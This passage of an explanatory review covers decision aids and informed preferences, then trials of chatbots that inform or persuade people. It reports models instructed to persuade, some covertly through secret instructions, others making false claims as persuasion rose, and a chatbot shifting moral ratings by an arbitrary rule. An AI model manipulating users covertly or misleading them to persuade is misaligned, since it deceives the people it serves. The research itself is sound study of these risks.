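If 10 people in 100 chose differently, the confidence interval allows anything from about 30 points less regret among those ten (3.05 / 0.1) to about 6 points more (0.59 / 0.1). If only 5 in 100 chose differently, the range is from 61 points less to 12 points more. The pooled result is evidence against the claim that aids lead people to make choices they will badly regret. It is much weaker evidence about whether people are glad to have changed their minds, because it is consistent with either a large benefit or none.

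Equal regret could also arise because people adapt to whatever they chose. *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*, a Canadian survey, describes regret as arising when people believe another option would have given better results. Patients can seldom check whether it would have. A man who has had prostate surgery knows what his side effects are like, but not how he would have felt during years of watchful waiting. He can only imagine the alternative, and may do so in a way that makes his choice look good.

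The psychologist Jack Brehm published evidence of this tendency in 1956. In his experiment, women rated household appliances, chose one of two to keep, and rated them again. Their ratings of the one they had chosen went up and their ratings of the other went down. Later researchers pointed out that part of this pattern would appear even if nobody's liking changed, because a choice also reveals which item a person liked better all along. If patients likewise come to approve of what they chose, those who had surgery and those who declined it will regret their decisions equally, however well they chose.

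Adaptation has limits, though. Ozdemir and colleagues cite research in which up to 61% of people who started dialysis later questioned the decision, especially if they had felt pressured or poorly informed. So a regret questionnaire can detect dissatisfaction when it is widespread. Measuring regret repeatedly would help show whether people are adapting. If they are, a difference in regret that appeared soon after treatment would fade as they got used to the results.

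Regret scores also leave out some of the patients who may have had the most regret. *Regret concerning treatment decisions in patients with primary or secondary brain tumors*, a 2026 study, reports that it under-represents patients who died early and that non-responders probably had more regret. The same problem affected the heart pump trial, and it could hide regret wherever the option patients turned down might have prolonged their lives.

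### Stability and approval

Stable preferences, like equal regret, do not clearly show that people endorse the change. Someone who has told her family and her surgeon what she wants has a reason to keep saying it even if she has changed her mind, and someone who has already had the operation can no longer act on a different preference. A lasting change also does not show that facts caused it, since a persuasive chatbot can change people's beliefs for months too.

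Researchers learn more if they ask for reasons as well as answers. In *Same, same, but different*, older people twice ranked cards describing what might matter to them at the end of life, such as not being short of breath. The researchers compared how 12 of them explained their choices each time. Some gave the same answer for different reasons. Others changed their answer but gave similar reasons, which did not explain the change. Sometimes the person had come to understand the words on the card differently, or the problem behind the choice had been resolved. The rankings alone would have made the first group seem stable and the others fickle.

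Values-choice concordance is in principle closer to endorsement, but the score depends on how researchers measure values and which option they think those values support. Researchers seldom ask trial participants whether they approve of their changed preferences, so the best evidence comes from interviews, such as those with the Australian women who talked about overdiagnosis over two years. *'I Don't Like Uncertainty, I Like to Know'* is another interview study, of patients with an eye cancer whom doctors had offered a biopsy to predict how long they would live. Three at first wanted the prediction but then declined it because the biopsy could damage their sight or spread the tumor. One had been ready to go along with the system's plan for her until a doctor friend went through the pros and cons.

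She could say what she had wanted, what she had learned and why it mattered, and she seems to have regarded the change as an improvement. That describes endorsement well, but it is one person's account, and she gave it after the decision.

A trial that asked people whether they approved of their changed preferences would be hard to interpret, because people generally think their current opinion is better than their previous one. If 90% of those who changed their minds after an aid approve of the change, this may show only that they have not changed their minds again. Researchers could allow for this by asking the same question of people in the control group who changed their minds without the aid. They could also ask everyone beforehand which preference doctors should follow if the facts changed theirs. Those who choose the later preference have approved of the process before knowing what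 it will lead them to prefer.

### What a fully informed person would want

People's approval of their changed preferences matters most if an informed preference deserves more weight than an uninformed one. Several philosophers have gone further and defined what is good for a person in terms of what that person would want with full information.

Richard Brandt's version, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), uses a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, vividly and at the right moments. Nobody may sway the person with praise, blame, rewards or the prestige of an expert. For Brandt, a desire that survives this treatment is rational, and what is good for people is what they would rationally desire. A decision aid is like a short, imperfect course of this treatment. The Boston dementia video is vivid, as Brandt wanted,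 while a booklet read once is neither vivid nor repeated.

In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton instead asks what a person who knew everything relevant and reasoned without error would want their actual self to want. His example is a traveler who feels ill and craves milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. If he fully understood his condition, he would want himself to drink clear fluids, and for Railton that is what is good for him.

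Railton asks what people who knew everything would want for someone who doesn't. Asking what they would want for themselves would imply that diagnostic tests are never worthwhile, because they would already know the results. Even so, an all-knowing adviser is a poor model for medical decisions. Such an adviser would know whether a particular woman's tumor was harmless and could tell her whether to have it treated, but real patients have to choose based on probabilities. Brandt's theory fits their situation better because he required only the information available at the time.

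David Sobel, in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), doubts that anyone could occupy the informed viewpoint. To compare two lives fairly, a person would have to know what living each one is like, and a description may not be enough to convey that. Living one life also changes how the next one seems. Somebody who has spent years as a monk will not experience wealth the way a person who has always been rich does. Having the person forget each life before starting another, and then remember them all at once, doesn't obviously help, since nobody knows how a mind would react to the shock of remembering.

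Connie Rosati argues in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) that a person who could appreciate every possible life would need a very different character from anyone's actual one. It is then unclear why an ordinary person should treat this stranger's preferences as authoritative, since the stranger could know more than she does without sharing her tastes.

Both objections have counterparts in the trials. A healthy person who dreads dialysis and a patient who has adapted to it are each informed in a way the other is not, and no further fact settles whose view should count. The philosopher David Velleman's earlier criticism of Brandt, from 1988, applies even more directly. The same facts can be represented vividly in words or in pictures, and each may produce a different desire, so telling people to represent the facts vividly doesn't determine a single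 desire. The experiments on survival and mortality figures are consistent with this, though some of their effect came from misreading.

These objections are strong against a definition of a person's good, but weaker against the more modest practice of correcting mistakes. If a woman wants an operation because she greatly overestimates its chance of success, we can see that something is wrong with her preference without imagining an all-knowing version of her. She wants the operation in order to get better, and it is less likely to achieve that than she thinks. Correcting her estimate has authority because it serves an aim she already has.

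This reply is convincing when an aid corrects a wrong number, but less so when the aid describes an outcome the person had never considered, such as overdiagnosis. She may have no settled view of how bad that outcome would be, and different accurate accounts might lead her to form different views.

### Preferences that people form when asked

Many psychologists think this is the usual situation. In "The Construction of Preference" (1995), Paul Slovic argues that people often build a preference while answering a question, and that the way they are asked affects what they build. The classic demonstration, from his work with Sarah Lichtenstein, uses pairs of bets, such as an 8 in 9 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 9 chance of winning $40. Most people say they would rather have the first bet, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each, many name a higher price for the second.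 Choosing seems to draw attention to the chance of winning, while pricing draws attention to the prize. If people were reporting a preference they already had, the two methods should agree.

"Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?" (Baruch Fischhoff, 1991) describes a range of positions on how much people already know about what they want before they are asked. At one end, people have a ready answer to any question about their preferences. At the other, they have only a few basic values and must work out everything else when someone asks. Where a person falls on this range probably depends on the subject. Most people know whether they like coffee, but few have had a reason to decide how much unnecessary surgery they would accept to avoid one death from cancer.

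Patients often seem nearer the second end. *Clarifying values: an updated review* (Fagerlin, Pignone and colleagues, 2013) describes a study of men with early prostate cancer who used a decision aid. The men had already talked to both a urologist and a radiation specialist, but within several hours almost all of them changed which treatment features they said affected their decision.

*Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, a survey of about 800 patients in family practices, found that people had trouble connecting general values to treatment. The median rating was 10 out of 10 both for living as long as possible and for being comfortable and suffering as little as possible, though someone who saw that these aims can conflict might be expected to rate one lower. Some ratings were also only very weakly related to the treatment people said they would want.

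Some evidence suggests that preferences can be stable. *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* reports a trial with seriously ill hospital patients. The researchers encouraged some patients to think carefully about whether they would want life support in four situations and made others answer on instinct. The two groups' preferences did not differ. If people invented their answers on the spot, we might expect those answers to depend on how they were told to think, so these patients may already have had firm views. But careful thought may not have been enough to help them, or it may have changed individual answers in opposite directions, leaving the group results the same.

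Even if people construct their preferences, some preferences are better than others, because a person can construct one from true or false beliefs, and after considering both options or only one. In work on environmental policy, Slovic and his colleagues compared the person asking the questions to an architect, who helps build a sound preference, rather than an archaeologist, who uncovers one that already exists. On this view, a good decision aid gives people accurate information and lets them see how it fits together. The comparison also shows how much influence the designer has, since two competent architects would design different houses.

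### A challenge to the aims of decision aids

Nelson, Han and colleagues (2007), in *Rethinking the objectives of decision aids*, question two standards by which researchers judge aids. They accept that clarifying values is central to a decision under uncertainty, but doubt that existing exercises can or should do it. They want researchers to answer ethical, methodological and conceptual questions before anyone recommends such exercises routinely. They also argue that reducing decisional conflict makes no sense as a goal and that researchers should drop it.

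If patients form their preferences only when asked about them, there is more reason to doubt values exercises, because a patient can't tell whether an exercise revealed a value or produced it. *Treatment decision aids*, an earlier article on the same problem, points out that the designers of aids have often left their assumptions about values unstated, which makes it hard for patients to object to them.

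Fagerlin and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from much the same evidence, even though Fagerlin also worked on the 2007 article. They argue that because patients' preferences may be unclear or unstable, it remains important to consider how an aid helps patients work out what they want. Without the exercise, the doctor's tone or the order of the pages would shape the patient's values instead. That seems right, but it supports giving patients some kind of help rather than any particular exercise.

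The trials available in 2013 were inconclusive. Values exercises improved the decision process in five of the eight trials that measured it, and there was no sign in any trial that they made things worse. Witteman and colleagues later found slightly fewer choices that conflicted with people's stated values and slightly less decisional conflict. These findings resolve some of the methodological questions, but the ethical question remains open, because a choice can agree with the values a person stated during an exercise even if the exercise produced those values.

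The case against reducing conflict as a goal has held up better. Decisional conflict combines several feelings, and some are worth relieving, such as feeling uninformed when the information exists. But choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one is hard, and a patient who finds it hard may have understood the choice perfectly. The patients in Singapore felt very sure after counseling with materials that omitted an option, while the Australian women became less sure when they learned of a harm. If the goal is to reduce conflict, the Singapore result counts as a success and the Australian result as a failure. It would make more sense to ask whether people are uncertain about the right things.

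### The wish not to know

Some people don't want the facts, although all of this assumes that they do. Huntington's disease is an incurable and fatal brain disorder. A genetic test can show whether the adult child of someone with the disease will develop it too, but most people at risk don't take the test. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had his genome sequenced but asked not to learn which version he carried of a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine requires doctors to respect such wishes, but allows the law to make exceptions in the patient's interest.

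The practical argument for respecting people's refusal of information is that they can change their minds and ask for it later, but they can't unlearn it. Bad news that would not affect any decision may bring years of dread with no benefit. Temperament matters too. Most of the eye cancer patients who accepted a prognosis did so because they dreaded living with uncertainty, but another person could just as reasonably dread the answer more.

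Another argument rests on autonomy. The bioethicist Roberto Andorno argued in 2004 that deciding what to know about one's own future is part of running one's own life, so forcing a fact on someone overrides their choice just as withholding it would. John Harris and Kirsty Keywood had argued in 2001 that autonomy can't support a claim to ignorance, because people who lack important facts have less control over what happens to them. Harris and Keywood are right that ignorance reduces control over later decisions, but people often give up control for good reasons, such as when they let a spouse handle the money.

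Full-information theories don't settle this in favor of disclosure, because what a person would choose with all the facts is a separate question from whether the person should receive them. Railton's account asks what a fully informed adviser would want for the actual person. An adviser who knew that the news was terrible, that nothing could be done and that the person would take it badly might well want them never to hear it.

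A wish not to know can rest on a mistake. Someone may refuse to hear about a disease because they assume it is untreatable, even though an effective drug exists. A doctor can often check for this without revealing the result, by explaining what kind of information is available and which decisions it could affect, and then asking whether the person wants it. The wish also carries less weight when other people would bear the consequences, as with an infection the person could pass on.

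Decision aids raise a milder version of the problem because they describe groups of patients, not the reader's own fate. Some of the Australian women found the information about overdiagnosis upsetting, and a woman might prefer to have her mammogram without hearing about it. If she knows that screening has harms and that she can read about them whenever she likes, there seems to be nothing to gain by insisting that she do so. Her preference for screening would still be uninformed, and a doctor who acts on it should not treat it as evidence of what she would want if she knew more.

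## Conversations with AI models: trials of informing and persuading

Unlike a decision aid, which gives every reader the same pages, a conversation can start from what a particular person wants to know. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make such conversations inexpensive, and researchers have begun to run randomized trials of them. In many of these trials, unlike trials of decision aids, the researchers told the model which answer to promote. The trials show how far a conversation can change what people say they want, but not always whether facts caused the change.

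### Chatbots and the HPV vaccine

The human papillomavirus (HPV) spreads through sexual contact and can cause cervical and throat cancer. A vaccine prevents most of these cancers, but many parents are reluctant to vaccinate their children. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose child was old enough for the vaccine but, as far as the parents knew, had not had it. JAMA Network Open published the trial in June 2026.

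The researchers randomly assigned parents to one of four groups. One group received nothing, and another spent at least three minutes reading their government's information about the vaccine. The other two spent at least three minutes talking to the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had told the model to encourage vaccination and given it each parent's main reason for hesitating. It replied in its usual style to one of these groups and in no more than three sentences at a time to the other.

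Parents rated how likely they were to vaccinate the child within a year, from 0 to 100. They did so about a week before the intervention, when the average was 27, and three times afterwards. The table gives the differences from the group that received nothing:

| | Official text | Chatbot, usual style | Chatbot, short replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention straight afterwards | +13.5 points | +12.1 | +8.4 |
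| Intention after 15 days | +6.1 | +3.3 | +3.8 |
| Intention after 45 days | +5.9 | +3.7 | +3.0 |
| Odds ratio for vaccination by 45 days | 1.57 (0.82 to 3.03) | 1.72 (0.89 to 3.31) | 1.14 (0.56 to 2.29) |

All three effects shrank by more than half within 45 days. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that only the official text had a lasting effect, because only its effect was still statistically significant at the end. This overstates the contrast, since the chatbot with the usual style only just missed significance and the 2.2-point gap between it and the text could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that a short conversation did no better than a good page of text.

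Even that comparison may make the chatbots look slightly better than they were. In the two chatbot groups, 39 and 33 parents began the session but never gave their answer, compared with nine in the group that read the text. Sehgal and colleagues estimated the missing answers statistically, but the parents who left were slightly more wary of vaccines than those who stayed.

None of the interventions detectably increased vaccination. But the confidence intervals are wide enough to include a large increase, and 45 days is a short time to arrange an appointment.

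Chatbots appeared more effective in two other HPV vaccine trials that Sehgal and colleagues discuss. In an American trial, a chatbot based on GPT-4 raised parents' intentions to vaccinate their children more than a government brochure did, but parents spent much longer with the chatbot and reported their intentions in the same session. In a Chinese trial, parents who could consult a chatbot for two weeks were more likely to book or get the vaccine than parents without one.

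In the Chinese trial, the chatbot did not change what parents said they wanted. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (2025) reports that the share willing to vaccinate their daughters fell slightly in both groups, from 74.3% to 70.9% with the chatbot and from 72.1% to 68.1% without it. Yet 49.1% of the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% of the others. The chatbot seems to have helped parents act on a preference they already had. By contrast, the Australian booklet about overdiagnosis had a clear effect on intentions but none on attendance.

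### A chatbot for genetic testing

Some cancers run in families because relatives share a harmful gene variant. American guidelines recommend genetic testing for many people who have had cancer, but few get it, partly because they usually need to see a genetic counselor first. In *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education*, Tundealao, Heidt and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot called Alex to provide the information a counselor would otherwise give. It used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and drew its answers from material that the team's experts had checked.

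In a pilot trial with 28 cancer survivors, researchers randomly assigned 15 to a chatbot called Alex, and 14 of the 15 created an account. The other 13 received a letter recommending an appointment with a counselor. Eleven of the 15 in the chatbot group had the test, compared with one of the 13 in the letter group. Six months later, the chatbot group had less decisional conflict (33 out of 100, against 53) and less regret (18 against 37).

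These differences are much larger than those decision aids usually produce. In the Cochrane review, aids lowered regret by about one point on average. But the trial was tiny, and the facts may have contributed little to the result. Both groups had similar knowledge scores after the intervention, averaging 4.0 and 3.9 out of 10. Tundealao and colleagues suggest that people in the letter group may have looked up the answers themselves.

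Alex also did more than inform. It could arrange for a laboratory to mail a testing kit to the person's home, which removed the need for an appointment. It also told users that testing was "highly recommended". Early testers had asked for more direct language, so the team used this phrase in place of questions about whether users wanted a test. That recommendation means Alex was not a decision aid in the strict sense. (Other testers had found Alex too forceful, and the team added an option to take more time before deciding.)

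The regret scores probably reflect relief at the results as well as approval of the decision. Of the 11 people in the chatbot group who had the test, seven had no harmful variant and four had a variant of unknown significance. Tundealao and colleagues say that both results were generally reassuring. Nobody in the group received bad news, so the trial can't show how people would have felt about their decision if they had. Most of the letter group had been told that they might carry a dangerous variant and still didn't know whether they did. Some may not have decided yet whether to have the test, in which case the regret questionnaire didn't apply to them.

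### Facts that get lost in conversation

A fact can change someone's preference only if the person hears it and takes it in. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found that models with good medical knowledge often failed to pass it on. In the trial, people had to recognize an illness and decide how urgently to get help, so their responses could be compared with correct answers.

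Three doctors wrote ten short accounts of someone falling ill at home and agreed on the best response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case. The researchers then gave the cases to 1,298 British adults. Some had help from GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, and the rest used whatever they would normally use, mostly an internet search.

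When the researchers gave the full case to a model directly, it named at least one relevant condition 95% of the time and chose the best response 56% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases and chose the best response in fewer than 45%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a response, and worse at naming a condition.

The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, often because people had left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with an incomplete description, and the person added symptoms later in only seven of those. People then chose among the models' suggestions only slightly better than if they had picked at random. The models named about two conditions per conversation, of which 34%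 were correct, while 39% of the conditions in people's final answers were correct.

The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The two usual ways of testing a medical chatbot would not have revealed these problems. The models did well on medical exam questions, and they did better with patients simulated by another model than with real people. However, the participants were describing an illness they had only read about. Someone who actually has a terrible headache might describe it better, or be too ill to describe it well.

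All three models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have followed. A stronger model may ask better questions and give fewer inconsistent answers, so these error rates shouldn't be applied to current models. But greater medical knowledge alone would not have helped much, since the models could already produce most of the answers. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues, 2026) tested an aid built on a newer model, OpenAI's o3, using the records of ten patients. Three specialists rated the aid acceptable for safety and for acknowledging the patient's preferences in 97% of their ratings, but for factual consistency in only 60%. In some cases, it attributed an improvement to one drug when the patient had improved on a combination. The study did not test whether the aid changed anyone's choice.

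### Deliberative polls as a standard

If a conversation changes someone's mind about a medical test, researchers can check whether the person now understands the risks more accurately. On a political question, such as whether to tax wealth, people disagree about what would count as an improvement. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose judging an AI model's influence by comparing it with that of a process people already trust.

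They chose the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organizers recruit a random sample of citizens and ask their opinions on a set of proposals. The citizens read balanced briefing material, discuss the proposals in small groups with people who disagree, and question competing experts. The organizers then ask their opinions again. The aim is to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider the issue properly, which is similar to the informed preference that decision aids are meant to produce.

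Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals concerned taxes, benefits, energy, voting and how chatbots should behave. The researchers asked 4,088 Americans for their views on some of these proposals before and after a conversation with one of six models from 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of the participants discussed the proposals, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone.

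About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said that the conversation had changed their views. Support for the proposals tended to move in the same direction in the conversations as it had in the deliberative polls. Conversations about travel showed no such pattern. The six models had similar influence, although people liked some of them considerably more than others.

Unlike the polls, the conversations did not bring people closer together. On a scale from 0 to 10, the polls narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the conversations left it about the same (0.03 wider). The overall spread of opinion shrank in the polls and grew slightly in the conversations, although that growth did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group.

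A benchmark that compares only average shifts can give the same score to two processes that affect people very differently. Suppose one party starts at 2 and an equally large party starts at 8, so the average is 5. A poll that moves them to 4 and 7 raises the average to 5.5 and narrows the gap between them from 6 to 3. A conversation that moves them to 2 and 9 also raises the average to 5.5, but it widens the gap to 7.

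Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear more than a fellow citizen with opposing views would. Another possibility is that meeting people from the other party has an effect that information can't, in which case even a fully candid model would not narrow the gap.

The approach is attractive because people only have to agree that the process is fair, not on which way opinion ought to move. Hewitt and colleagues note that no poll is free of bias, because someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing material. They add that poll results go out of date and that these results came only from Americans. A model might also sometimes do better than a poll, for example by telling people something important that the briefing left out, and it shouldn't be marked down for that. They therefore recommend investigating large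 differences one by one and advise against training models to match the polls.

A model could also match the average shifts in the polls by flattering or misleading people rather than giving them good arguments, so similar shifts don't show that people changed their minds in a similar way.

### Could decision aid trials serve as a standard?

Decision aid trials share some of the advantages of deliberative polls. Experts have reviewed many of the aids, which are supposed to set out the options without recommending one. A researcher could choose a decision that a good trial has studied, have similar people discuss it with an AI model, and compare the change in their preferences with the change in the trial. The Australian booklet lowered intentions to have breast screening by 13 percentage points. If a conversation covering the same facts lowered them by 40 points, the researcher would have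 reason to check the transcripts for persuasion.

But the 13 points should not be treated as the correct answer, because similar facts had no effect on intentions in Spain, and some of the drop in Australia may have come from the disputed figure for overdiagnosis or from the way the booklet presented it. A model that reproduced the Australian result exactly might be reproducing the booklet's faults.

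Comparing models with decision aids also poses a statistical problem. DeliberationBench needed proposals on which opinion had shifted by different amounts, because a correlation can't be detected without variation. For most types of surgery, aids have little average effect on what people choose. A model that influenced no one would therefore match those results well, but so would one that pushed half its users toward surgery and half away from it.

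Decision aid trials would be more useful as a standard for what people learn than for what they should prefer. Researchers can judge whether a woman has a realistic idea of her chance of overdiagnosis more easily than whether she should want a mammogram, and they have tested knowledge in more than a hundred trials. If people who talked to a model ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who read the decision aid, and their choices fit their values at least as well, a different average preference would not count against the model.

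The best comparison would be a single trial that randomly assigned people to the aid, the model or usual care, so that differences in country, date and questionnaire could not affect the results. The HPV trial had this structure, except that the official text and both chatbots favored vaccination. A version with a neutral text and a neutral chatbot would come closer to testing the effect of information.

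### Persuasion with many facts, some of them false

When researchers tell a model to persuade people, giving information works best. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The newest models dated from early 2025, and stronger ones have followed. Each model argued for a position the researchers had chosen, and people rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

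A conversation with GPT-4o changed political opinions 41% more than a 200-word message that the same model wrote. In the HPV trial, conversations did no better than the official text, but that text was about three times as long as the political message, and parents spent at least three minutes on it. A conversation may beat a short message mainly because it contains more information.

The researchers also randomly assigned the models different persuasion strategies. Some instructions called for stories or appeals to the person's moral values, and others for facts and evidence. The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument using information about the person added less than half a point on average.

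The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that led models to make more of these claims tended to be more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, though with so few strategies the estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 0.05 to 0.99). A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than ten under the other strategies.

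People seem to respond to evidence, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This may be because a model that has to produce 25 supporting facts in a few minutes runs out of true ones. People can't check claims that quickly during a conversation, so false claims may persuade them just as well.

This result makes it harder to interpret any trial in which people receive a lot of information and change their minds. They may feel well informed and be able to give reasons for their new view even if some of those reasons are false. This is less of a problem in trials of decision aids, because somebody can check a booklet before anyone reads it. A model writes something new for each person, so researchers have to check the conversations afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues did this for 466,769 claims, using both models and professional fact-checkers.

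They also asked some people for their opinions again a month later, when 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. In the HPV trial, about 44% of the official text's effect remained after 45 days, as did about a third of the two chatbots' effects. The trials measured different things, but they offer no sign that an honest source makes an opinion last longer.

### Moral judgments that stayed changed

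A small study from Hong Kong illustrates the same problem, but with changes in opinion that did not fade. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative whose work is poor. The participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. It argued for leniency on acts they had rated above 5 and for a stricter view on acts they had rated below 5. They discussed other acts with a second chatbot that avoided moral questions.

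Among the 47 people who returned after two weeks, the average rating of acts that the chatbot had defended fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation and was 6.8 at follow-up. Only 26 of these people had discussed acts that the chatbot condemned, and the average rating of those acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4 straight after the conversation and was 4.7 at follow-up. Ratings of the acts discussed in neutral conversations hardly changed.

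The chatbot always pushed people toward the middle, which is an obvious weakness in the design. People who give an extreme rating once tend to give a less extreme one the next time anyway, because their answers vary. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation, but with so few participants, the size of the effect is still very uncertain.

If the effect is real, it shows why a view's stability can't establish that the person endorses it. The chatbot chose its direction by a rule unrelated to which view was better supported, and people moved in either direction kept their new view for two weeks. If the rule had been reversed, they might have kept the opposite view just as long. A rating that stays at 6.8 also doesn't show what a person weighed and why, which the women in the Australian interviews who returned to wanting screening could explain.

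Participants rated the two chatbots as about equally convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer that they did not notice the attempt to influence them. This evidence is indirect because someone can notice an argument without finding it especially convincing. A better test would be to tell participants the chatbot's instructions, show them their original ratings, and ask whether they wanted to keep those or the new ones. Someone might well want their original ratings back after learning that the chatbot would have argued the other way if they had started on the other side.

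### Eight weeks of covert argument

Most experiments on persuasion pay people to discuss a topic the researchers picked. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion by a chatbot that people were using for their own purposes. They built an assistant that ran on two recent models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited 3,160 American voters who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

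For the next eight weeks, one group had a version of the assistant with secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was told to raise the subject only when a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants had the ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

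Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one overt conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects correspond to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month.

One reason for the difference is that basic income seldom came up. The assistant mentioned it in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. That was after the researchers had added an economic news story and suggested topics to the home page, because only a third of the group had encountered the subject in the first five weeks.

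Rarity is not the whole explanation, though. The instructions raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the covert argument affected only those people, its average effect on them was

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

which is still only about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. The covert passages were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation about basic income, compared with 212 words in the overt one. A passing remark is a much weaker argument than a sustained discussion.

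Timing somewhat exaggerates the contrast between the overt and covert effects. The researchers measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation, while many people in the covert group had last heard an argument weeks before. If the overt effect faded as GPT-4o's did in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 0.13 and 0.15 standard deviations would remain after a month, still about four times the covert effect.

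The covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more inclined to persuade than the control group did, and they were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would therefore find it hard to persuade its users both strongly and secretly. However, they tested only one issue and one restrained set of instructions, and they did not try training a model to be more persuasive, as a company could.

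People recognized the overt conversation as an attempt to persuade them, rating it 1.55 standard deviations higher on that question than people who had chatted about autumn rated theirs. It still changed their opinions, so knowing that a chatbot is arguing for one side evidently does not stop people from being persuaded. Openness about an attempt to influence people is therefore not enough to show that they approve of how it changed their opinions.

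## How an AI assistant could inform people before acting for them

A chatbot that only talks can change what someone wants, but an AI assistant that books appointments, buys tickets and sends emails can also act on that preference. If the preference is based on a mistake, acting on it can have consequences within seconds.

In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old man with arthritis tells his assistant to book a knee replacement at a private hospital and pay the non-refundable deposit. He has mentioned that he expects to be winning at singles tennis again by summer, but the medical evidence suggests this is too optimistic.

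### Three ways to handle the request

The assistant could pay the deposit because he told it to. It could hold back because it predicts that he wouldn't want the operation if he knew more. Or it could tell him about the likely results, ask him again and do what he then says.

When an assistant follows an instruction, the user knows what to expect, but instructions leave things out. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) give the example of a traveler who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover.

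Acting on a prediction would avoid some of these mistakes, but even simple preferences are hard to predict. Ellis and Huang had 267 American adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries, write instructions for an AI agent, and then choose between 13 new pairs. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 matched 71% of a person's new choices when given the written instructions and 74% when given the earlier choices instead, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The agent did as well with just two earlier choices as with the instructions, apparently because people find it hard to put what they want into words. When an AI wrote the instructions, the agent did about as well as with all 13 choices.

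The lotteries were also an easy case because the odds were on the screen. To predict what the man with the bad knee would want after learning something new, an assistant would have to estimate a choice he has never made. If it was wrong, it would never find out, because he would not get to choose.

Trial results don't show which people will change their minds once they're informed, so an assistant has to ask. In Australia, the booklet about overdiagnosis lowered the number of women who intended to have a mammogram by 13 in every 100. An assistant that assumed every woman would change her mind would be wrong about most of them, and one that assumed no woman would change her mind would be wrong about at least 13 in every 100.

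### Informed preferences as a goal of alignment

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as they should or as people want. In "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished six things a system might follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. A system that follows informed preferences does what the person would want if they were rational and knew the facts.

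Gabriel thought this goal had an advantage over following instructions, because the system would not act on a person's mistakes. But somebody has to decide which corrections to make, and a well-informed person may still want to harm others. He preferred to look for principles that people with different moral views could all accept. Harm to others is rarely an issue in a decision about a knee operation, but somebody still has to decide which corrections to make, and full-information theories face the same difficulty.

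Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that satisfying people's preferences, even informed ones, should not be the basic goal of AI alignment. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so it is unclear what a system should follow when those preferences change or conflict. They propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standard of a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on what that standard requires.

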